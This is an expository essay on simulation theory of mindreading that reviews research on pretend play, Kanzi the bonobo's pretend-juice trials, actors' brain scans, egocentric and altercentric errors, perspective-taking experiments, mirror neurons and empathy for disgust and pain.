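Quotation works in much the same way. A reporter who writes that John said "The king of France is bald" does not imply that France has a king. Leslie noticed that verbs for mental states also behave like this, and that their peculiarities match the forms of pretending. Jacqueline can believe that the king of France is bald although France has no king, just as a child can pretend that there is a spoon when there isn't one. John can believe that the cat is white when it isn't, just as a child can pretend that a clean doll is dirty.

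A child can still reason about what she has decoupled. She knows that an upturned cup spills its contents and that spilled liquid makes a table wet, and she can apply this to pretend tea. Leslie proposed that anything she infers from a decoupled premise is itself decoupled, so she concludes only that the table is wet in the game.

Leslie tested how children reason about pretend events by using pretend tea parties, which he described in 1994. The child "filled" two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter turned one of them upside down, shook it, put it back and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both had been empty throughout, but when asked for the empty one, two-year-olds pointed to the cup that the experimenter had turned over.

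Leslie also thought that the decoupled copy comes with a record of who is pretending, so that a child watching her mother represents something like "Mother pretends, of the banana, that it is a telephone". Children would then use the same kind of representation to pretend and to understand someone else's pretense, and pretend play would be the earliest sign of mindreading. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith used this model to predict that autistic children would have trouble with tests such as Sally-Anne (Friedman and Leslie 2007).

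But if two-year-olds can already represent what their mothers are pretending, it is strange that they take another two years to pass the false-belief test. Several of Leslie's critics think that young children understand pretense only as a way of behaving. On this view, the child sees her mother acting as people would act if the banana were a telephone, and joins in without thinking about her mother's mind. Friedman and Leslie object that this makes the child "a behaviorist about pretense". They cite a brain-imaging study in which adults who watched pretend scenes showed activity in regions associated with thinking about minds. This is weak evidence about toddlers, because an adult watching someone pretend may have thoughts about that person's mind that a two-year-old does not.

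### A separate store for pretend premises

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich keep the idea that the mind holds pretense apart from belief, but drop the requirement that a pretender think about minds. They start from the familiar picture of a mind that draws inferences from its beliefs and uses its beliefs and desires to make decisions. They then add a third store, the Possible World Box, which contains a description of how things would be if some premise were true, whether or not the person believes the premise or wants it to be true. Calling it a "box" means that the states in it play a different role from beliefs and desires, not that it is a place in the brain.

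Suppose someone pretends that there is a burglar in her basement. She puts this premise in the box, and her ordinary inference system starts working out what else would be true. The system needs background knowledge, so it can also draw on her beliefs. She has to keep out the ones that contradict the premise, such as her belief that the basement is empty. Nichols and Stich propose that she does this with the same system people use to revise their beliefs after surprising news. When Stich heard that President Kennedy was dead, for example, he had to change many beliefs at once. Nobody knows how people do this so quickly, but they do it constantly, so they could also do it when pretending.

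Inference doesn't supply every detail of a pretend game, so Nichols and Stich posit a further mechanism that invents the rest. They asked ten college students to act out short scenes and interviewed them afterwards. In a fast-food scene, a student playing the cashier took $20 in play money for a $4.85 order and correctly returned $15.15. A student playing a restaurant customer refused the wine list because in real life she wouldn't want to be asked for proof of age, but she also made up an allergy to pepper. Another student, playing a waiter, brought a customer a Japanese sword for his lamb chops and then, in the scene, accidentally beheaded a guest with it. The study was not designed as an experiment, so these are only illustrations, but they suggest that people use both their own habits and free invention to fill out a role.

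The separate store explains why the students did not come to believe that they had been in a restaurant. It also fits a 1991 experiment by Gopnik and Slaughter, in which three-year-olds had no trouble remembering what they had pretended earlier, although most could not report a false belief they had held. The children evidently store what they pretend differently from what they believe.

So far the theory explains how people imagine a scenario, but not why they act it out. Nichols and Stich explain the acting with an ordinary belief and a real desire. From the description in the box, the pretender comes to believe that she would call the police if there were a burglar. She also wants to behave in a roughly similar way, so she reaches for the telephone. The behavior doesn't have to be identical. One student touched the digits 9-1-1 without pressing them, because she did not want the police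 to come.

### Whether pretenders want what their characters want

Robert Gordon and John Barker sketched a simpler account in 1994, in which pretending resembles off-line prediction except that the pretender carries out the decision. A child making mud pies adds to her beliefs the premise that the mud is pie, reasons from it, and acts. Nichols and Stich replied that this does not explain her motive. A child who has just eaten a large lunch will happily pretend to eat mud pies but would not eat a real pie, so believing that the mud is pie cannot motivate her.

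An imagined desire for pie would give her a motive, but Nichols and Stich object that if it worked like a real desire, she should put the mud in her mouth and swallow it. They also cite a three-year-old boy who announced on a jungle gym that he was a pussycat, then climbed down, lay on the ground and said he was a dead pussycat. Since a dead cat has no desires, imagining its desires cannot explain why he lay down.

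Other philosophers think imagined desires are indispensable. Gregory Currie argued in 1995 that if people understand others by simulating them, they have to simulate what others want as well as what they believe. He concluded that there must be states that are related to desires as imaginings are to beliefs. He and Ian Ravenscroft developed this view in a 2002 book. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say that imagination recreates the mental states of others.

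David Velleman reached a similar view in 2000 by considering what play is like for the child. He held that a child playing an elephant imagines being an elephant, with an elephant's wants, and that this imagining moves her to act directly, without her asking how elephants behave so that she can copy them well. If she were acting on a desire to imitate elephants, she would be viewing the game from outside, more like an adult giving a performance than a child lost in play.

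I take neither side's argument to be conclusive.

Someone absorbed in an activity need not be thinking about her reason for doing it, so a real desire to play elephants could move a child without her thinking about it. The mud pie example doesn't rule out imagined desires either. Nichols and Stich say that the child stops short of eating because she has a real desire not to eat mud, and that desire could also keep her from acting on an imagined one. The dead cat example is harder for defenders of imagined desires to answer. They probably have to admit that some pretending is plain imitation, and claim only that children also pretend in another way when they play something that has desires.

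The dispute matters because it concerns how much of a character's mind operates in the person playing it. Suppose a girl is playing a pirate who wants treasure. Nichols and Stich hold that the pirate's greed is part of a description in her mind, and that only her own desires move her, including her desire to play. Currie and Velleman hold that she has a state that works like greed and pushes her toward the treasure. Both sides can accept that she reuses her ordinary reasoning to work out what the pirate would think, but they disagree about whether she also reuses her capacity to want things.

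The off-line model requires that people can both reason from beliefs they don't hold and decide from desires they don't have. If Nichols and Stich are right, pretend play is evidence only of the first ability.

### Being afraid of something imaginary

A pretender's feelings might show whether she shares her character's wants, because feelings depend on wants as well as beliefs. Pretending can cause feelings. In a recorded play session, a four-year-old called Val suggested pretending that a monster was coming, and her friend Abe refused because it would be too scary. Adults react physically to imagined scenes too. Nichols and Stich cite a 1992 study in which men's heart rates rose when they imagined their partners having sex with someone else.

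In a 1991 study, Paul Harris and colleagues showed four- and six-year-olds an empty box and asked them to pretend that it held a creature, friendly for some children and frightening for others. The children said that the creature was only pretend. Yet some were wary of the box, and many went to investigate it when the experimenter left them alone. They may have begun to wonder whether the creature was real, which would mean that pretending had affected what they believed. Or they may simply have been continuing the game.

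Nichols and Stich can explain the fear without a leak. They suspect that the emotional system responds to what is in the Possible World Box much as it responds to beliefs, so an imagined monster can frighten a child who knows there isn't one. As Currie observes, people fear a tiger because they believe it is about to attack and want it not to. A child really does want not to be attacked, so the fear doesn't require an imagined desire either. It would be more telling if a child playing a villain felt disappointed when the hero escaped, because she would be reacting to the failure of a plan she never really wanted to succeed.

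### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, adapted the tea party for a 43-year-old ape who communicated with people by pointing at symbols and could respond to spoken English. Kanzi first had to point to whichever of two containers held real juice, and he was right in all 18 trials. An experimenter then pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, pretended to pour one cup back into the jug, and asked where the juice was. Kanzi got no reward for the right answer, but he chose the cup that still held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials. The trial counts come from Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026), a biologist's blog post about the paper.

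He might have thought the cup held real juice. In a second experiment, he could choose between a cup of real juice and an empty one into which the experimenter had pretended to pour some. He took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. A third experiment repeated the first with a pretend grape and two jars, and he was right in 31 of 45 trials.

Kanzi therefore did better than chance, but he may not have been imagining anything. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), suggests that Kanzi chose by elimination. Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them, and if he had to pick one of two apparently empty cups, the one nobody had emptied was more likely to contain something. Daniel Povinelli similarly says in Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?* that Kanzi may only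 have recognized which cup the researcher had left alone.

The test with real juice does not rule out that Kanzi suspected there might be something in the empty cup. Krupenye argued in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that Kanzi would have chosen the cups equally often if he had thought both contained juice. But an ape with only a suspicion should still prefer a cup that is visibly full.

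A two-year-old at Leslie's tea party could also pick out the upturned cup without imagining any tea. The case for children is stronger because they pretend without prompting, for example by drinking from empty cups. Harris told Live Science that for this reason it would be a big leap to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, and Michael Tomasello told the Associated Press that he would want to see Kanzi pretend to pour water himself. There are older reports of something like this, such as the one in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* that Kanzi often pretended a make-believe dog or gorilla was biting him. But these are anecdotes about one ape with a very unusual upbringing, and he died in 2025.

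Even if Kanzi did imagine the juice, the experiments tested only his ability to keep track of what was true in the game, which both sides of the dispute about desires accept as part of pretending. Nobody asked him to act as another creature or to want what it wanted.

### Actors in a brain scanner

Actors have their own theories of how to behave as another person. Traditions such as Kabuki and commedia dell'arte start with trained gestures and movements. Konstantin Stanislavski, whose method dominates actor training in North America, started with the character's mind. His actors study a character's motives and circumstances beforehand, but in performance they are meant to live through events as if these were happening to them. These two approaches resemble the imitation and imagined-wanting accounts of pretend play, respectively. Most acting theorists regard the two approaches as complementary.

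In *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019) reported the first brain-imaging study of acting. They scanned 15 young actors, 11 of them women, who had trained in Stanislavski's approach at the same university. The actors read questions such as "Would you tell your parents if you fell in love?" and silently improvised their answers. In one scan they answered as themselves, and in another they said what a close friend would do. In a third they answered as themselves in a British accent. In the fourth, the men answered as Romeo and the women as Juliet, at the time of the balcony scene. The actors took about a minute to get into character, and afterwards they rated how far they had felt in character, averaging 7.5 out of 10.

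Actors showed less activity in regions along the middle of the frontal lobes involved in thinking about oneself when they answered in character than when they answered as themselves. Thinking about a friend reduced activity in some of the same places, but less strongly and over a smaller area. Acting produced more activity than any other condition in part of the precuneus, toward the back of the brain. Brown and colleagues suggest that the frontal reduction reflects a loss of self, and that the precuneus activity reflects an actor splitting her attention between herself and her character.

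The accent condition makes the first suggestion doubtful. The actors were told to answer as themselves, yet putting on the accent reduced frontal activity in a similar pattern, though more weakly. Brown and colleagues take this to mean that changing how one speaks is already a small step away from oneself. But the reduction might come from something else the accent and the role share, such as the effort of controlling an unfamiliar way of speaking.

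The results also call for caution because the group was small and had similar training, each scan contained only nine questions, and the actors answered silently, so nobody could check what they said. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the actors already knew much about how they or their friends would answer, but had to invent answers for Romeo and Juliet. Some of the differences could therefore reflect invention rather than a change of identity.

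The frontal reduction included part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Suzuki and colleagues found to be active both when people learned about their own rewards and when they simulated another player's. The reduction does not establish that actors stop using their own way of valuing things when they play someone else. A mechanism may still be working when its activity is reduced, and the questions did not measure how much the actors valued anything. An actress might have answered as Juliet by imagining that she wanted what Juliet wants, or by remembering the play and working out what Juliet would say. Brown and colleagues accept that their actors had to rely on such knowledge to some extent, and the scans cannot show whether the actors did anything more.

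## Keeping another person's view apart from one's own

Simulationists say that people who predict others by simulating them rely on quarantine, which means keeping their own beliefs and feelings out of the simulation and the simulated ones out of their own conduct. An actress playing Juliet has to do both. She knows how the play ends and Juliet doesn't, so she has to keep that knowledge out of her performance. She also has to keep Juliet's passion for Romeo out of her dealings with the actor who plays him. If people do mindread by simulation, their quarantine should sometimes fail, and psychologists have looked for the resulting mistakes.

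### Why reuse needs a barrier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote. When you imagine standing in the voting booth, candidate A seems the obvious choice. Then you remember things your acquaintance has said, how she dresses and what she eats, and you try to imagine being someone with those habits. That person might choose candidate B. To reach this answer you have to hold back your own preference for A, which takes effort because it is a real preference that your decision-making normally acts on.

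You can't hold back all your own beliefs, though. Your acquaintance has countless beliefs, and you can pretend to have only a few of them. You rely on your own for the rest, just as someone pretending that there is a burglar in her basement relies on her real beliefs about burglars. So you have to use the beliefs you share with your acquaintance and hold back the ones you don't, and you often won't know which are which. If you hold back too few, you make an egocentric error and treat your own view as hers. On Gordon's view, people start by assuming a shared world, so they make this error whenever they fail to notice that the assumption needs correcting.

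Reusing one's own belief-forming mechanism also risks letting the other person's view affect one's own. Someone who simulates Sally forms a pretend belief that the marble is in the basket. If the simulator doesn't keep this belief separate from their own, they may hesitate before looking in the box, even though they know the marble is there. Psychologists call such effects altercentric, meaning centered on the other person.

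A detached model does not obviously need a barrier of this kind. People who apply laws about belief and desire can store "Sally believes that the marble is in the basket" as a fact about Sally. That fact doesn't conflict with their own belief about where the marble is, just as knowing that a clock is ten minutes slow doesn't change what time they think it is. Simulationists have therefore counted egocentric errors as evidence for their view.

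### When one's own knowledge gets in

The best-studied egocentric error is the curse of knowledge, the tendency to overestimate what less-informed people know. De Vignemont and Mercier (2013), in *Under influence*, give the example of business experts who failed to discount their own knowledge when predicting the earnings forecasts of people with less information.

Birch and Bloom (2007) looked for the same bias with a harder version of the Sally-Anne test in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister Denise moves it to another container and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Adult participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Some knew that the violin was now in the red one, while others knew only that Denise had moved it.

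Vicki has most reason to look in the blue container, whatever the participants know. But the red container now stands where the blue one was, so she might go there instead. Participants who did not know where the violin was gave her a 71 percent chance of looking in the blue container and a 23 percent chance of looking in the red one. Those who knew it was in the red container said 59 and 34 percent. Knowing that it was in the purple container, which was not in the old spot, made no significant difference to a third group's estimates. Birch and Bloom concluded that what adults know biases their predictions when the other person might plausibly act in line with it.

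This effect turned out to be smaller than first reported. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven versions of the experiment with 3,074 people in all. The first found no effect, and the combined estimate was 0.20 standard deviations, less than half the original 0.47. An experiment would need 394 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. The ratings also varied in ways that a leak of knowledge does not explain. In two experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container rated the red container higher than people who did not know where the violin was, and in another they rated the red container lower.

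The bias seems to be real. Farrar and Ostojić (2018, *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*) found it reliably in experiments with 283, 281 and 744 people, using a task in which the object can be anywhere along a continuous space. But adults with time to think evidently keep most of what they know out of their judgments about Vicki. Young children may find this much harder, and *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* raises the question of how much of their trouble with tests like Sally-Anne comes from this difficulty.

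Adults make more striking errors when they have to act on what someone else says. In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults* (Keysar, Lin and Barr, 2003), a "director" told participants how to move objects around a grid. Each participant had first hidden an object in a bag, so the director did not know what it was. If the hidden object was a roll of tape and a cassette tape lay in plain view, the director could only mean the cassette when she said "the tape", but participants often took her to mean the roll.

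Keysar and colleagues concluded that adults often fail to use their understanding of other minds. De Vignemont and Mercier point out that the participants may have just picked the object that best fitted the director's words, without thinking about her mind at all. In that case, they were not running a simulation that their own view could leak into. Rubio-Fernández (2017) also disputes that the game reliably tests whether people use their understanding of minds when they communicate. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt note that in ordinary conversation, adults quickly take account of what the other person believes.

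Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed in 2004 that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it, step by step, until the result seems plausible. They tend to stop too soon, so their answer stays too close to their own view. As this account predicts, people took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than that they would see it the same way. Their judgments became more egocentric when they had to hurry, and less so when they were rewarded for accuracy.

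However, people need not always start from their own viewpoint. In *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, Samuel and colleagues (2025) had people practice interpreting things from other viewpoints. For a while afterwards, the participants could make hand movements that matched another person's viewpoint as easily as ones that matched their own.

People's feelings, as well as their knowledge, can affect how they judge another person's view. In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to say that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. They were also more likely to say this about themselves if they were in the hikers' place, and this expectation largely accounted for their predictions about the hikers. A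 simulationist would expect this, since a bodily state changed how people imagined the situation for themselves and they attributed the result to someone else.

### When the other person's view gets in

In 2010 Dana Samson and colleagues showed people pictures of a room containing an avatar, with red discs on one or two of the walls. In some pictures the avatar faced all the discs, and in others some discs were behind its back. On some trials, participants had to say how many discs they themselves could see, so the avatar was irrelevant. They were still slower and made more mistakes when the avatar saw a different number.

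De Vignemont and Mercier caution that the extra mistakes appeared in only two of the three experiments. In those two, participants sometimes had to answer for the avatar instead of for themselves, and because they were hurrying, they may have answered the wrong question. In the third, they never had to answer for the avatar, and they were slightly slower but made no extra mistakes.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes attributes the delay to a shift of attention. A figure facing left draws people's attention to the left, so they notice the discs there first and take longer to count the rest. Heyes calls processes like this submentalizing, because they produce the same results as mindreading without representing any mental states. If she is right, objects that point in a direction should cause the same delay. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* describes an experiment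 in which a picture of a desk fan seen from the side interfered about as much as a man in profile.

Other experiments suggest that the avatar's mind does matter. In a study reviewed in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, people made altercentric errors with an avatar, an arrow and even a two-colored block, but the effect was largest with the avatar. The effect correlated with people's self-reported empathy and perspective-taking only with the avatar. Furlanetto, Becchio and colleagues (2015), in *Altercentric Interference in Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking*, put goggles on the avatar and found interference only when participants believed it could see through them. Heyes's explanation does not predict this, because the avatar faced the same way in either case.

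But this evidence is inconsistent. Neuroscience News' *How Others’ Perspectives Shape Our Thoughts* describes a blindfold study of 234 people that found no interference when participants had to use their own experience to work out what someone else could see. *Beyond avatars and arrows* replaced the avatar with an unfamiliar object, described to some participants as an alien and to others as a mineral formation. The object interfered with participants' answers, but there was no evidence that the description mattered. Pesimena and Soranzo (2022), in *Both the domain-general and the mentalising processes affect visual perspective taking*, compared a cue that had only social features with one that also pointed somewhere, and concluded that both attention and mindreading contribute. That is probably the safest reading of the disc experiments as a whole, and it makes them weak evidence of a leaking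 simulation.

Speiger and colleagues (2025) tested false beliefs instead of lines of sight in two preregistered experiments, with 113 and 157 people. Participants searched for a hidden object themselves, and another agent's false belief about its location biased where they searched. The bias appeared only in participants who had already answered questions about where the agent would look, and who had started with the case in which the agent was mistaken. So other people's beliefs seem to intrude when something has given people a reason to think about them, rather than automatically.

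### Whether these errors favor simulation

Goldman argued that only simulation theory can account for egocentric errors. Theory theorists can reply, as Stich and Nichols did, that people fill the gaps in their theory by assuming that others are like themselves. Goldman thought it less plausible that adults rely on this assumption, since they make these errors even in situations as simple as Keysar's game.

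Yet assuming that other people are like oneself would often be sensible. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, cite a 1987 experiment in which married people predicted each other's preferences less accurately than they would have by assuming that their spouses agreed with them. If other people usually are like oneself, a good theory of people should include that fact, and relying on it will sometimes produce egocentric errors. De Vignemont and Mercier discuss a similar argument and conclude that we cannot use egocentric errors to choose between simulation theory and its rivals.

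That seems right for the curse of knowledge. The thirsty people at the gym are harder for a theory theorist to explain, because a stored rule about hikers has no obvious reason to change after a workout. She could say that people first imagine how they would feel and then apply the rule that others are like themselves. But then the prediction comes mostly from imagining one's own reaction, which is close to what simulationists believe.

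Altercentric errors seem at first to count against simulation theory, at least in Goldman's version, in which people understand others by starting from their own minds. If they start there, another person's view should not be able to displace their own. Carruthers thinks that people interpret themselves and others with a single faculty, so on his account mix-ups in both directions would be less surprising.

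De Vignemont and Mercier answer that the two kinds of error arise at different stages of a simulation. People make egocentric errors at the start, when they fail to replace their own beliefs with the other person's. They make altercentric errors after a successful simulation. Someone who has simulated Sally correctly has a pretend belief that the marble is in the basket, and she has to remember that the belief is Sally's. She may lose track and take it for her own. Or she may know whose belief it is and still act on it, like a soldier who thinks a night attack is a bad idea but attacks because his officer thinks it is a good one. On this account, simulation makes altercentric errors more likely.

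Simulation theory may predict too many failures to keep another person's view apart from one's own. De Vignemont and Mercier point out that egocentric errors are common, so if the theory is true, this quarantine must often fail. People should then often act on other people's false beliefs too, and natural selection should have worked against this tendency. For example, someone who came to treat death caps as edible, just from watching a person who thought they were, could die from eating them.

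A simulationist could reply that the barrier need not be equally strong in both directions. Assuming that a friend knows what you know usually causes only a misunderstanding, whereas acting on a belief you know is false can kill you. We would therefore expect evolution to have produced a stronger barrier against the second mistake. The experiments fit this, since altercentric effects have mostly been small and dependent on the task.

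Brain scans offer some support for the idea that the two errors have different causes. *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task* reports scans of 82 adults doing a version of Samson's experiment. When people reported their own view while the avatar's differed, activity increased in areas that included the right supramarginal and angular gyri, near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The researchers associate this pattern with telling self from other. When people reported the avatar's view while their own differed, activity increased in a partly different set of areas, including the precuneus and the left frontal pole.

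These differences do not show that anyone was simulating. A person who used a theory to work out how many discs the avatar could see would also have two numbers in mind and would have to report the right one. Altercentric errors are therefore also compatible with theory theory, which would explain them as mixing up two answers rather than as interference between two uses of one mechanism.

*I'll Believe It Unless It's Too Absurd* reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Participants reproduced the length of a line while another person in the scene viewed it from elsewhere. If people simulate what the other person sees, their answers should lean toward that person's view only when they have a realistic idea of how things look from there. The experimenters showed some participants a plausible picture of the other view, some an implausible one and some none. As simulation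 theory predicts, participants who saw the plausible picture showed a clear bias and those who saw no picture showed none. But the implausible picture also produced a bias, though a weaker one, and the researchers concluded that people were relying on a rule of thumb informed by what they had seen.

### Whether trying harder helps

If people misjudge others because they fail to set their own views aside, deliberately trying to do so should help. Eyal and colleagues described several tests of understanding other people to 336 survey participants, and 68 percent predicted that people who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would do better. The researchers then tested this prediction in 25 experiments.

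In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by saying what emotion a face expressed, whether a smile was genuine or whether someone was lying. Some were told to imagine being the other person, and a control group received no instructions. The instructed group took longer and reported trying harder to adopt the other's perspective, but they were slightly less accurate. In the next nine experiments, couples or strangers who had just met predicted things like each other's opinions and taste in jokes, and again perspective-taking did not help.

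Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.32. The harm was inconsistent, however. In the test with smiles, for example, perspective-takers did significantly worse in one experiment and significantly better in another. The finding that perspective-taking has no consistent benefit is therefore more secure than the finding that it does harm.

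Perspective-taking did make people less egocentric. In four of the experiments, which included the story about Vicki's violin, participants who tried to see things as Vicki did rated her less likely to look where the violin really was. This made them more accurate because Vicki is always wrong about the violin's location in the story. In most of life, the other person isn't guaranteed to be wrong. Someone who sets aside her own taste in films to predict her husband's has to rely on some other guess, which may be less accurate than her own taste would have been. When told to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did, participants became more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

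The experiments cast doubt on the idea that more imaginative effort makes a simulation more accurate. A person can imagine harder and still not know which beliefs and desires to start from. But the experiments don't show that simulation is a bad way to predict people. The control groups also had to predict what others thought or felt, and they may have been simulating without instructions. In one experiment with couples, some people were asked to recall what their partners had said and done instead of imagining being them. This is closer to using stored knowledge, and it worked no better.

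The last experiment tested this by letting some people question their partners. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as "I have somewhat old-fashioned tastes and habits", on a seven-point scale. People who could use any strategy got 4.9 answers exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. Other participants could ask about only half of the statements, and their accuracy improved only on that half. The people who had asked were no more confident in their predictions than those who had only imagined being their partner.

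## Empathy and mirroring

The people at the gym had to imagine being lost hikers before their own thirst could influence what they said about the hikers. Other people's feelings often affect us with much less effort. If you see a stranger sniff a carton of milk and recoil, you may feel slightly disgusted before you have thought about the stranger. Simulationists call this mirroring, in which a mechanism involved in your own actions or feelings also becomes active when you observe someone else's.

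Goldman distinguished mirroring from the kind of simulation a chess player uses when she imagines her opponent's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the chess player's simulation high-level because it is typically conscious and under her control. Mirroring is low-level simulation, which is automatic, usually unconscious, and triggered by something the person perceives. If people recognize feelings by mirroring them, then recognizing that someone is disgusted involves being a little disgusted oneself.

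### Sharing, recognizing and caring

The word "empathy" covers several things. If Anna sees Ben cut his thumb, she may share his feeling, wincing and feeling something unpleasant herself. She may recognize his feeling, judging that he is in pain. And she may care about him and want the pain to stop.

Sharing another person's feeling, recognizing it, and caring about it can each happen without the others. Newborn babies often cry when they hear other babies crying, although they presumably don't know that anyone else is upset. A paramedic can know how badly a patient hurts, and work hard to relieve it, without feeling anything like pain. A torturer also has to recognize pain, but has no concern for the person feeling it.

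De Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer proposed a strict definition of empathy in 2006. You empathize with someone if you are in an emotional state that resembles theirs, you are in it because you observed or imagined their state, and you know they are the source of yours. The babies fail the last condition, which requires them to keep track of whose feeling it is.

Mindreading requires recognizing another person's feelings, so simulationists have to show that people recognize feelings by sharing them. On Goldman's account, seeing John's disgusted face activates Lisa's own disgust mechanism, and she attributes the resulting state to John. Gallese and some others think Lisa's mirrored disgust represents John's without any further judgment. On both accounts, someone who could not feel disgust should have trouble recognizing it in others.

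### Mirror neurons

In the late 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues in Parma were recording from single neurons in area F5 of the macaque brain, which helps to control movement. Many of these neurons tracked what the monkey was trying to do, regardless of the movement it used. Some, for example, fired when the monkey grasped an object with either hand. Some F5 neurons also fired between trials, when the monkey sat still and watched an experimenter set out the next object.

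Further experiments confirmed that some F5 neurons respond both when a monkey performs an action, such as bringing food to its mouth, and when it sees someone else do the same. The researchers called them mirror neurons and later found more in the parietal lobe. They proposed that the neurons encode the intention behind an action, whoever is acting. On this view, a monkey that sees a hand reach for a raisin understands the movement as grasping because its own plan for grasping becomes active.

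In 2001, the Parma group tested mirror neurons in monkeys by hiding the end of a grasping movement behind a screen. About half of the neurons still fired as the hand disappeared, provided the monkey had already seen an object behind the screen. These neurons were evidently responding to more than the sight of a hand grasping an object.

Gregory Hickok, who studies the brain's speech circuits, became the best-known critic of this account. According to the science magazine *Nautilus*, he had begun opening his talks by saying that his work had nothing to do with mirror neurons, and this drew him into the debate. In 2009 the editor of the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* invited him to write a critique.

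Hickok objected that nobody had tested whether monkeys need mirror neurons to understand actions. Researchers would have to disable the neurons and see what the monkeys no longer understood. He also pointed out that many people whose strokes have left them barely able to produce a sentence still understand words well. They should not be able to if listeners understand words by activating the machinery they use to speak. People also understand actions they could never perform, such as a bird taking off.

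Hickok thinks that mirror neurons help an animal choose its own response to what it sees. Cecilia Heyes has a related account of where these neurons come from. A monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps something, so its neurons for grasping could come to respond to the sight of grasping through ordinary learning. In 2007, she and her colleagues trained people to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa. After this training, seeing one finger move prepared the muscles of the other finger.

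Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia replied in 2010 that mirroring lets people understand actions "from the inside", as something they could do themselves. They accepted that people can also recognize actions without mirroring them, which gives up the claim that recognition requires mirroring. This makes their position easier to defend, but they would still have to show that understanding actions from the inside improves people's predictions.

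### Mice that watch fights

Researchers can switch neurons on and off much more easily in mice than in monkeys. In *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023), Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and their colleagues at Stanford studied a part of the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, that can trigger attacks in male mice. *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes how the team started fights by putting one male into another's cage while a third male watched through a transparent divider. Nearly the same set of neurons was active in fighters and watchers.

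The watching mice's neurons responded only when those mice were facing the fight, and stopped responding when the experimenters turned off the lights. They did not respond when other mice sniffed, groomed or ran on a wheel. They also responded in mice that had never fought or seen a fight before, which is hard to explain by the kind of learning Heyes proposes.

When the researchers inhibited these neurons, the mice attacked and rattled their tails in threat only a third as often as normal. Activating the neurons made the mice attack male intruders three times as often as usual, attack females too, and rattle their tails at their own reflections. The neurons therefore help cause fighting. But this is only half of what Hickok asked for, because the experiments tested whether mice could fight without the neurons, but not whether they could understand a fight without them.

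The neurons may simply make the watcher aggressive. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) re-examined neurons in the same region because they thought the Stanford group had recorded from a relatively small sample. They focused on a signal that builds up during an encounter and persists afterwards, which they interpret as the intensity of an aggressive state. About 70 percent of the neurons contributing to this signal were the same whether a mouse was attacking or watching an attack.

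*Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* (2025) reports that male mice become more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse attack, but not after watching a stranger. This extends the Stanford finding and suggests that a watching mouse shares something like the fighter's state, but it does not follow that the watcher represents the fighter as aggressive. For a similar reason, a scientist quoted by Bodemeier Loayza Careaga in *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* doubted that the hypothalamic neurons should count as mirror neurons. She regards mirroring as a cognitive ability, and most of the evidence about this part of the hypothalamus concerns producing behavior.

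The amygdala neurons that predicted the choices of a monkey's partner are almost the opposite case, since they mostly played no part in the monkey's own choices.

### Disgust and pain in the scanner

In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues looked for mirroring of emotions. They scanned 14 men who watched films of people sniffing the contents of a glass and looking disgusted, pleased or neutral. The men then inhaled foul and pleasant smells themselves. Part of the left anterior insula, a region of cortex folded inward at the side of the brain, responded to foul smells and to disgusted faces.

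Simulationists offer a reason the brain might work this way. Disgust keeps people away from spoiled food and parasites. If seeing another person's disgust activates the same mechanism, people can learn what not to eat without tasting it.

The following year, Singer and colleagues scanned 16 women whose partners sat beside the scanner. Colored signals showed each woman whether she or her partner was about to receive a shock to the hand, and whether it would hurt. Her anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex, which are associated with the unpleasantness of pain, responded both to her own pain and to her partner's. Areas that register the location and physical qualities of pain responded only to her own. The researchers concluded that people share the unpleasantness of another person's pain but not its sensory detail. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires also responded more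 strongly to their partners' pain.

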